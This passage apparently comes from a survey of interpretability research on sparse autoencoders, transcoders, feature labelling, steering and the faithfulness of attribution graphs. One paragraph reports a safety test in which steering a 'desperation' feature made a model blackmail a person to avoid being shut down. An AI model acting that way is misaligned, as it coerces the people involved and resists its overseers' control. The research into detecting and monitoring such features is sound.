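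A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave clearer evidence that a label can miss part of what a feature does. Steering it at −200 reduced the share of answers with disclaimers from 97.2% to 61.1%. All the steered answers were written as "we", up from 5.6%, and 88.9% of them were intact. These percentages come from 36 answers at each strength, across three prompts. A check of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other coherent switch of this kind, but the strengths that change the model's voice there also tend to damage its text.

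The study also found that the disclaimer feature may be redundant with two others, labelled as philosophy of mind and wonder, although the three point in nearly perpendicular directions. When the researchers suppressed any one of them at a strength of 500, Qwen could still write a recipe or explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, it sometimes kept the layout but lost the content. A recipe for tomato soup gave the main ingredient as "Tomato Vc. 100+". Such placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers, but in none of 360 when the researchers suppressed five other groups of three features.

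Part of the difference may arise because three vectors together change the activations more than one does. A single feature at a strength of 1,000, which distorts the stream about as much as the three together, produced placeholders in 1 of 90 answers, and the margins of error for the two results overlap slightly. The researchers also subtracted the vectors at every token, including those where the features were silent, so the experiment is weaker evidence about the features' normal role than an ablation would be.

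### Two features that fire on "green"

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers described two cross-layer transcoder features that looked almost the same on their feature pages but had different effects. They asked a model, "What is the color of grass?", and told it to answer in one word. The two features were in similar middle layers and fired on the same token of the prompt. Both had top examples from computer code about the colour green, and both promoted tokens related to green.

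Inhibiting one of these features, which the researchers called Feature B, changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting Feature A had no effect on the answer. To find out why, the researchers looked at each feature's connections to later features, ranked by TWERA, the measure that adjusts virtual weights for how often features fire together. Feature B was connected to features for naming colours in various languages and in code, including one that makes the model output "green". Feature A was connected to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages.

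If Feature A helps produce hex codes, inhibiting it should affect answers that are hex codes. The researchers therefore asked the model, "What is the hex value of green?" It normally answered 00FF00, which is correct, but with Feature A inhibited it answered 0000FF, which is blue. This is a good test because the researchers used the feature's connections to choose a new prompt, and the feature then had the effect they expected. The result also shows that the failed ablation on the first prompt was not evidence that Feature A does nothing.

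In another case, the prompt asked for the colour of a sapphire, and three features looked as if they could be about blue. One seemed to be about colours in general, another about the group red, green and blue, and the third about naming blue. Only inhibiting the third changed the answer, from "blue" to "red".

The researchers then tested whether connections help to predict such effects. They collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. It did this several times with the features in different orders. With $n$ features in the group and the correct one in place $r$, the score is

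$$\frac{r-1}{n-1},$$

so a perfect ranking scores 0 and random guessing averages 0.5.

| Information given for each feature | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 |
| Top examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Top examples alone were hardly better than guessing, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen features with similar descriptions. Adding the list of promoted tokens helped very little, and the downstream features helped more. Even so, a score of 0.355 in a group of five means the correct feature ranked about 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. The size of the improvement is also uncertain because there were only 10 groups.

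The researchers applied the same method to a safety test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognised the scenario as a test and refused to take part. The researchers had found several features related to desperation, with similar top examples and promoted tokens. Most were connected to features for discussing desperation, and only one to features that suggested acting on it. Strengthening that one made the model resort to blackmail, while strengthening the others did not. Someone monitoring the model could not have identified the feature that led to blackmail from the description "desperation" alone.

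### Detecting and steering

A feature that detects a property well is often poor at producing it. Arad and colleagues (2025) scored features both as input features and as output features, and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen report that high scores on the two rarely occurred together. A researcher who chooses a feature for steering by reading its top examples is therefore likely to choose one that does not steer well, though it may still be useful for monitoring.

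Features that affect the output may do so in different ways. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) compare value-like features, which seem to carry a piece of information, with pointer-like features, which seem to carry out an operation. A feature for Paris would be value-like, while one that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt would be pointer-like. The second term comes from pointers in computer programs, which store the location of a value instead of the value itself.

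One study examined three sparse autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. To find value-like features, it searched for those that could change the country the model associates with a city without changing other facts about the city. For pointer-like features, it used tasks in which the answer depends on the prompt, such as continuing a random sequence of words that appeared earlier, applying a rule about made-up words, or following a pattern of translations. It kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples across many different prompts.

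These pointer-like features mattered as a group. In a task where the model had to learn labels for random words, ablating nine features from one autoencoder reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating other sets of nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. Across all 12 combinations of task and autoencoder, the drop was larger for the selected features than for the matched sets, though it ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points.

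Hoang and colleagues then ablated each feature on its own in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens:

$$\Delta^{(c)} = \text{scores without the feature} - \text{scores with it}.$$

If a feature always pushes the output the same way, these changes should point in about the same direction in every context $c$, even if their sizes differ. The table combines the results for the three autoencoders and leaves out value-like features with too few usable contexts.

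| Effect across contexts | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 25 (0.2%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| A small set of directions | 2,032 (19.1%) | 3 (1.3%) |
| Opposite or separate directions | 26 (0.2%) | 0 |
| Scattered | 2,589 (24.4%) | 74 (31.0%) |
| No pattern assigned | 5,960 (56.1%) | 159 (66.5%) |

Scattered effects make sense for pointer-like features, because a feature that helps copy both "apple" and "car" has to raise the score of a different token in each case. Value-like features more often had an organised effect, but it usually involved several directions. Removing a feature for France may make other countries more likely in one sentence and other languages more likely in another, because later layers respond differently to the same decoder vector depending on the context.

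The fixed list of promoted tokens on a feature page cannot show this. But the results cover only one layer of one small model, and more than half of the features fitted none of the patterns, so it is unclear how far the comparison applies to features in general.

Researchers can also label features by what steering them does. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) did this for Gemma 3 4B in *Many Are My Names*. For each feature, they generated 72 steered texts and 36 unsteered ones from the same 12 prompts. A language model described the most consistent difference between the two sets, and the researchers checked its descriptions by hand. Steering some features made the model step out of a character it was playing and comment on the role as an AI assistant. These labels describe effects directly, but they depend on strong steering, at plus or minus twice the highest activation the feature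 had reached in the researchers' texts. Weaker, more typical activations may have other effects.

### Testing a whole attribution graph

Testing a chain of features in an attribution graph takes more than one intervention. In the graph for the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the features on each word activate features for saying that word's first letter in the right position of the acronym. The letter features for D and A lead to "say DA_" features, which lead to "say DAG".

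Ameisen and colleagues reversed each group of features in turn. Reversing the features for a word suppressed the features for its first letter, and reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also suppressed "say DA_", as the graph suggested. Reversing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the answer, but multiplying its activation by −5 had a clear effect. The "say _A" group contained one feature and the "say D_" group contained six, so the same factor produced a much smaller change for "say _A".

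Some of these results are more informative than others. Suppose that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C makes a word more likely. To get the edge from A to B, researchers calculate how A's decoder vectors affect B's score. If they then reverse A and keep the attention patterns fixed, B will almost certainly drop, because the intervention largely repeats that calculation. The effects on C and on the word test the graph better, because they also depend on parts of the original model that the graph may have left out.

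To test more than a few selected chains, the researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation between these effects and the influence calculated from the graphs was 0.72, where 1 means both methods put the pairs of features in the same order and 0 means the orders are unrelated. Few pairs had a large calculated influence and no actual effect, or the reverse. Calculated influence also predicted the effect of an ablation on the model's output better than direct edges or the strength of the feature did. The graphs are thus a fairly good guide to which features are worth testing, but a rank correlation does not show that they give the right size for each effect.

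A more demanding test is to make the same changes to the local replacement model and the original. The two give identical outputs on the unaltered prompt because of the error nodes, but they may respond differently to a change. Ameisen and colleagues compared the resulting shifts in activations. One layer after the change, the shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The normalised squared error was about 0.4. Most of that must come from the difference in direction, because even a shift of the ideal length would leave an error of $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$.

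The discrepancies grew over later layers. The directions of the shifts became gradually less accurate, and their sizes could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. The researchers suspect this happens because the replacement model keeps the normalisation fixed, whereas the original recalculates it after a change.

These results are compatible with the many successful interventions in the same work, which usually changed groups of features and checked only whether other features became more or less active. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. A graph can pass such tests and still be too inaccurate to predict how a single feature affects another many layers later.

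### The same output by different steps

A replacement model might match the original's activations perfectly and still compute them in a different way. Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how far the two models use the same steps. Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee mechanistic faithfulness, or even predictions close to the original's. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that transcoders reproduced the MLPs' outputs about as accurately as some simplified sets of the model's own neurons. But when these replacements ran as complete models, the transcoders' predictions were substantially further from the original's than the neuron sets' predictions were.

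The Copenhagen prompt shows how a graph could leave out real steps. In the graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer transcoder's shorter graph omits this reinforcement, so it is unfaithful if the reinforcement happens in the original model. Nobody knows what steps the original model takes, though, so we can't tell from this example which graph is right.

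In August 2025, Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, therefore used a network whose steps he knew. It computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two ReLU neurons:

$$|x_i| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

Trained on random inputs, a transcoder found almost exactly these two kinds of feature. Olah then made 5% of the training examples the same input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The network treats this input like any other, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it, which adds

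$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p^\top x - b)$$

to the output. With $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, for example, the feature is silent unless the first three inputs add up to more than 2. On $p$ they add up to 3, so it fires at 1 and produces the whole correct answer. The standard solution would need three active features. The sparsity penalty therefore favours memorising $p$, and the more often $p$ appears in training, the more this saves.

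The transcoder gives the correct output for $p$ but computes it differently from the original network. If the third input drops from 1 to 0.5, only the third output of the original network changes. The special feature lowers all three outputs from 1 to 0.5, so other features would have to correct the first two. A researcher who looked at the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the network had memorised $p$.

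Olah suggested comparing how the two models respond to small changes. A layer's Jacobian is a grid of numbers that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. At $p$, each of the original network's first three outputs depends only on its own input, but in the special feature each output depends on all three inputs. Training can penalise this difference with the term

$$\mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{transcoder}}\,v\rVert^2,$$

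where the $J$s are the Jacobians and $v$ is a random direction. In the toy model, the penalty removed the special feature, although some of the others remained slightly distorted. Olah presented the work as very preliminary. He also expects that a perfect match would be undesirable in real models, because superposition adds small, irrelevant effects to the Jacobian.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) makes a related argument about the design of cross-layer transcoders. Its toy network takes four inputs, each 1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. In the first layer, four neurons compute

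$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1).$$

Exactly one of the first two neurons outputs 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and the same holds for the other two neurons with $c$ and $d$. A neuron in the second layer adds up the four outputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU, so it fires only if both pairs differ. The network needs this intermediate step, and cutting the link between the layers breaks the network.

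A cross-layer transcoder learned to reproduce both layers of a two-layer network perfectly without using any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly into the second layer. A graph of these features would show one step, although the network takes two. Ordinary transcoders recovered both steps.

The researchers trace the shortcut to the sparsity penalty. A feature that is already active can write to more layers with little increase in the penalty, because the penalty depends on the combined length of its decoder vectors. If it writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas the lengths of four separate features' vectors, each of length 1, would add up to 4. The tanh function further reduces the penalty on the longer vector.

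Results from real models are similar but less conclusive. In GPT-2, a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while ordinary transcoders had similar numbers throughout. In a test on a software licence that Gemma 2 2B had memorised, ordinary transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs helping to predict the word "sell". Weakening and reversing these features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph looked like pure memorisation. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how Gemma completes the licence, so the cross-layer graph could still be correct.

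One critic replied that unfaithful steps matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model with inputs other than 1 and −1. The researchers agreed that this would be useful but defended a stricter standard. They argued that two models could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school, and an account of how one multiplies would still be wrong about the other. Another critic thought the licence example might show only that this particular transcoder had missed a feature. The researchers had also proposed measuring the length of each decoder vector separately and adding the lengths, which would remove the lighter penalty for writing to many layers. Someone who tried a version of this on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across the layers.

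### What a firing implies about the model itself

Even if a feature passes these tests, its label can suggest more about the model than the evidence supports, especially if the label is a word such as "desperation". Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes appears to react emotionally in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They found internal representations of emotion concepts and, according to the summary in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, showed that these representations influence what the model writes. Danilov and colleagues cite the study as showing that activations just before a reply begins predict the emotion the reply will express.

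According to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers, training pushes a model to act like a character with human traits, and the model also learns general representations of abstract concepts. It may therefore be natural for the model to develop "internal machinery that emulates aspects of human psychology". This is a claim about how the model produces its behaviour, and it could be true whether or not the model feels anything.

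Interventions cannot show whether a model experiences what its features represent. Inhibiting the "green" feature changed what the model said about grass, but this is no evidence that the model sees colours. Similarly, a desperation feature that leads to blackmail shows that a representation of desperation can drive the model's behaviour, which is a reason to monitor the feature. But the experiment would have come out the same whether or not the model experienced desperation. Danilov and colleagues, who studied how a model represents the characters it plays, state that their findings do not establish consciousness, subjective experience or moral status. Stanford's Luo Lab, commenting on the emotion study, sees promise in a kind of psychiatric monitoring of language models but considers it debatable whether the models' emotional computations can teach us about emotional computations in biological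 brains.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) examines which of a model's representations the model can report. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread's summary, Claude can report on, control and reason with a small, privileged set of representations, while a much larger amount of its processing is automatic.

The title refers to global workspace theory, which holds that information in the brain becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once. On that theory, a workspace in a language model might be relevant to whether the model is conscious. But the theory is disputed, even for humans, and the only claim in the summary is that the model can use certain representations in certain ways. Being able to report a representation is also different from experiencing it.

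The finding suggests that many features fire and affect the answer even though the model can't describe them. Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate account of how it added 36 and 59 is consistent with this.

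## Whether the features and connections belong to the network or to the method

Features come from a second network that researchers train, and a larger dictionary or a different random start would give them a different list. The connections would differ too, because researchers compute them from the features. Researchers who ablate or steer a feature take that feature as given.

### Splitting

Larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower features, which researchers call feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues found this when they looked for a "say during" feature. Barez and colleagues give an example of useful splitting, in which a feature that fires on "bank" in both senses may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks. In a less useful case, the new features detect the token "bank" in any context.

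Sparsity also favours features that combine several properties. The philosopher Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, points out that a larger dictionary can have a separate feature for every combination of colour and shape, such as "blue square", so its features are further from basic units.

If this continued indefinitely, no dictionary size would give the network's own features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argued in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026) that it does not. They assume a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation vector is exactly a sum of a few directions, called atoms, from one fixed stock. If the atoms occur in every combination and at varied strengths, no other well-behaved dictionary can rebuild every vector with fewer active features per input. A dictionary with fewer entries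 would sometimes need at least twice as many active features. If colour and shape vary independently, the theorem rules out the combined features, because a single "blue square" direction cannot rebuild a vector that is strongly blue and only faintly square.

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the stock of atoms, and they rebuild activations only approximately. For these, Peng and colleagues prove a weaker result. If $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active, with the most common atoms first, a dictionary of $m$ entries recovers atom $i$ whenever

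$$p_i \ge C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + p_{m+3} + \dots),$$

where $C$ is a constant. The proof assumes a suitable sparsity setting. Larger dictionaries should then keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

The researchers give an example of why a small vocabulary would include ordinary concepts. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might save an entry by inventing one word for the pair. But to describe a tree on its own, they would need that word plus another for "no pavement", so they would do better with separate words for trees and pavements.

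Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features. In the 4,096-feature dictionaries, 72.6% of the features for one model and 69.4% for the other had a close match in every larger dictionary, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder vectors.

This is far more than the theorem guarantees. If the frequencies of atoms fell as $1/i^2$, the guaranteed number of matches would grow only in proportion to the square root of the dictionary size. For a dictionary of 4,096 atoms, that is a constant times 64. The high share of matches is therefore mainly an experimental finding, and it may not carry over to the activations of single tokens inside a chat model.

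Some of the features that did change had combined several subjects. One feature, from a dictionary of 4,096, fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers films. The largest dictionary had separate features for these subjects, so a narrower feature is sometimes a better description.

### Absorption

Researchers call it absorption when a specific feature fires in place of a general one. For example, an algebra feature may fire instead of a mathematics feature. Grindrod gives the example of a feature for women's names that comes to mean "women's names except Lily" once the dictionary has a separate feature for Lily.

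This lowers the sum penalty. Suppose the model represents the name Lily as a general direction for women's names plus a perpendicular direction for Lily specifically, each at strength 1. Using two separate features gives a penalty of $2\lambda$. A single "Lily" feature that points halfway between the two directions can rebuild the same vector with an activation of $\sqrt2$, which gives a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty is therefore lowest when the general feature does not fire on Lily.

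Peng and colleagues' results for inputs that begin with the letter "a" show the effect. The table gives the share of inputs on which each feature fired, for two dictionaries trained on a Gemini embedding model.

| Input begins with | General "a" feature, 512 entries | General "a" feature, 2,048 entries | Specific feature, 2,048 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ah | 100% | 100% | None listed |
| ab | 96% | 24% | 87% |
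| ap | 88% | 34% | 89% |
| as | 99% | 39% | 78% |

Someone who used the general feature in the larger dictionary to detect the letter would miss most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as". Barez and colleagues suggest comparing a feature with a simple linear classifier for the same property. If the classifier responds strongly and the feature does not, absorption is a likely cause, especially if another active feature points in the classifier's direction.

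In still larger dictionaries, the general "a" feature recovered, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts. But when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. So the limit on active features seems to have caused the absorption here more than the size of the dictionary did. The largest Gemini dictionary contained 114,762 pairs of a general feature and a more specific one, some of which formed chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

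Another remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It divides the dictionary into groups and trains the early groups to work without the later ones. If $\hat x_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ features only, and the groups end at $m_1, m_2, \dots$, the reconstruction loss is

$$\lVert x - \hat x_{1:m_1}\rVert^2 + \lVert x - \hat x_{1:m_2}\rVert^2 + \dots$$

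The settings in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) divide 16,384 features into groups of 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,704. The first 512 features have to reconstruct every activation by themselves. If a feature for women's names in that group did not fire on "Lily" because a later group had a more specific feature for it, the reconstruction loss for the first group would increase.

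Grindrod notes that this design reduces both absorption and combined features but does not reliably order its features from general to specific. In his sample from a Matryoshka dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, the first group included a feature for error handling in a particular kind of code, while a feature for the word "the" was in the last group.

### Different random starts

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize average similarity, once using encoder vectors and once using decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both methods gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. The autoencoders shared 42% of about 33,000 features on one MLP of the small model Pythia-160M, and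 30% of about 131,000 features on Meta's Llama 3 8B.

Even among nine dictionaries trained on Pythia from different random starts, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had good labels. One, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 on a detection test. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

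Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found features reappearing more often in a larger study. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other dictionaries. The average was about 75%. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and around 10% in at most 5%. These figures are hard to compare with Paulo and Belrose's because the models and dictionary sizes differ and Gerasimov and colleagues matched only decoder vectors.

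The unstable features also mattered less individually. They fire less often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable features, but removing the stable features still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more. Of the labels for unstable features, 38.9% mentioned substrings, compared with 11.3% for stable features, whose labels more often described phrases or broader meanings.

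Longer training reduced the share of unstable features until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Classic ReLU autoencoders had almost no unstable features, but they explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK autoencoders with a similar number of active features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs span nearly the same subspace, though their individual directions differ. Similarly, any two perpendicular arrows can be used to describe positions on a floor. To show that this ambiguity can make features unstable, they built artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In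 such a case, the plane is a property of the data, but the particular directions within it come from the autoencoder. The researchers do not claim that this explains every unstable feature in a real model.

The training text also makes a difference. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, pairs of dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their features. For comparison, principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most, gave at most 15% shared directions, with a median of 1%. The overlap between the dictionaries is therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the collections.

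Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They compared BatchTopK autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, 2.2% of features matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion, and after 50 million, 28.9% did. Reconstruction at 50 million tokens was already close to the reference, so a researcher who checked only reconstruction would have missed that most of the features were still different.

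There is also evidence that features recur in different language models. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature had a close counterpart in a second model, and other groups have matched individual neurons between models. Lan and colleagues, cited by Ghosh and colleagues, found that the spaces spanned by features are similar across models, which supports the view that the networks have common structure. As with Gerasimov and colleagues' subspaces, though, two spaces can be similar even if the units inside them differ.

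Two dictionaries can have matching features and still differ in their connections. Vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. Suppose two dictionaries give matched features the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.71), and a later feature has the encoder vector (0, 1) in both. The virtual weight to the later feature is 0 in the first dictionary and 0.71 in the second.

### Partly random dictionaries

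In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a dictionary of real features from one that is partly random. They began with artificial activations in 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features with random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 features and a target of 20 active ones, matching the true values.

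When all the true features were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, counting a feature as recovered if some decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it. TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

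Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The bias towards frequent features fits Peng and colleagues' theory, but the theory doesn't explain the failure with equally common features. The test may be harsher than a real model in one respect, since it has only five dimensions for each active feature, compared with about 14 in the researchers' main experiments on Gemma 2 2B. On the more structured data of SynthSAEBench, with 100 active features, the average similarity between true features and their closest matches was 0.83 for TopK and 0.38 to 0.50 for the other designs.

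Nobody has a list of true features for a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normally trained autoencoders with three deliberately handicapped versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder vectors keep their random starting directions, and training can change only the encoder.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the decoder vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
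- Frozen encoder: the encoder vectors stay random, so training can change only the thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers used four tests. The first measured the share of variance explained. The second measured interpretability, using detection scores for the features' labels. The third, probing, measured how well a simple classifier could recognise a property of a text, such as its language or sentiment, from a single feature, where guessing would score 0.5. In the fourth, causal editing, they exchanged feature activations between two words, for instance to make the model place Paris in Japan while still associating it with French.

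The best handicapped versions scored close to the trained autoencoder, with 0.87 against 0.90 on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. In the results for BatchTopK autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the 0.69 on probing and the 0.73 on editing come from different handicapped versions.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
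|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single handicapped version matched the trained autoencoder on everything. Across two models and three layers, the trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 comparisons and on causal editing in 20 of 30, with three random starts for each.

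The handicapped versions are also only partly random. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each feature should fire, and both interpretability and probing scores depend on that. When the encoder was random instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 on interpretability.

The vectors in the soft-frozen decoder can also move considerably. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a vector turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the vectors have practically no chance of pointing exactly along an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, the variance explained fell to 0.69, while the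 probing and editing scores fell only to 0.64 and 0.68.

Some of the tests evidently do a poor job of separating good dictionaries from bad ones. On Llama 3 8B, one frozen JumpReLU version explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the trained autoencoder.

The experiments do not show that trained features are random. Korznikov and colleagues present the results as criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders. They recommend that anyone proposing a new design train the same three baselines and report the gap on each test, preferably with several random starts. They did not test transcoders, the tools behind attribution graphs, so the size of the gaps for those is unknown.

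Gerasimov and colleagues' study, published four months later though not as a reply, suggests a useful additional check. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The features could still get high scores for their labels, but few reappeared from one random start to another. The same check should expose a frozen decoder, because two sets of random directions would almost never match. Even two soft-frozen vectors that moved as far as allowed towards the same feature would have a similarity of only about 0.36, well below the usual cut-off. Reappearance doesn't prove that the network uses a feature, since different runs could produce the same error.

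### Curves instead of directions

Some instability may arise because the model represents a quantity along a curve. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how a language model decides where to break lines of text, which requires tracking how many characters the current line already contains. The paper found families of features that each respond to a range of positions and together cover a curve in activation space.

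In a simplified version, the model represents a position in the line by the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ on a circle, where the angle $\theta$ grows with the number of characters. A dictionary has features pointing at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees. Each feature's score is the cosine of the angle between its direction and the point, and each has a threshold of 0.8.

| Position of the point | 0° feature | 30° feature | 60° feature | 90° feature |
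|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40° | 0 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0 |
| 50° | 0 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0 |

The same two features fire at both positions, and only their relative strengths show that the point has moved. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes position in two ways, either by which features are active and how strongly, or by movement along the curve. The features give a usable description, but the boundaries between them need not correspond to anything in the model. A dictionary with directions at 15, 45 and 75 degrees would describe much the same part of the circle.

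A follow-up on open models, T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, also found features whose activation rises and then falls as the position in the line increases. Automatic labels often missed the role of these features in counting, which is understandable because the passages that activate such a feature may have nothing in common except their position in the line.

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem does not cover this case because it requires atoms to occur in every combination, and features for distant positions in a line never fire together. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which Gerasimov and colleagues cite, argues more generally that a concept with several dimensions can have several equally valid sets of features. If so, we should expect differences between random starts.

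### Other choices of unit

Researchers could go back to studying neurons, which are certainly part of the network, instead of extracting features. Sets of neurons preserved a model's predictions better than transcoders did, but neurons are harder to interpret and provide no units for the residual stream.

Transformers trained to have few nonzero weights have connections that are easier to understand, but it is unclear how much these models reveal about ordinary ones, which may be organised differently.

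A compromise is to modify an existing model so that its features are easier to identify. Barez and colleagues explain that sparse descriptions are more likely to be unique when the directions in the dictionary are nearly perpendicular, which is unlikely in ordinary language models. They describe work by Miller and colleagues (2026), who continued training a language model jointly with an autoencoder and pushed the decoder vectors closer to perpendicular. Each activation then has a unique description in these features. But the features belong to the modified model, so researchers would have to use that model instead of the original.

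Parameter decomposition divides up the weights instead of the activations. It writes a network's weights $W$ as a sum,

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + P_3 + \dots,$$

and looks for components $P_i$ such that, on any one input, most of them can be removed without changing the output. In Olah's toy network that computes absolute values, a natural component would contain the weights of the two neurons that handle one input. If that input is zero, the component makes no difference.

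The components of a parameter decomposition must add up to the original weights, which guards against some invented mechanisms. The transcoder in Olah's example learned a special feature for one frequent input. A parameter decomposition could include such a shortcut only if other components cancelled the extra weights. But the requirement doesn't determine how finely to divide the weights, and favoring few active components could produce its own version of splitting.

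### Whether a feature has a meaning of its own

Even if everyone agreed on the units, it would be unclear whether each one has a meaning by itself. Grindrod discusses this question in terms of language models and word meaning. On a holistic view, a word's meaning depends on its relations to many other words. Language models seem to fit this view because words with similar meanings lie close together in their activation space. On an atomistic view, a unit can have its meaning whatever the others mean, and a dictionary that labels each feature separately seems closer to this view.

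Extracted features also suggest a third view, that word meanings are built from parts. The meaning of "king" might consist of features for masculine, royal and leader. Grindrod considers a simple argument that because an autoencoder rebuilds the activations for a word by adding up features, those features must be the parts of the word's meaning.

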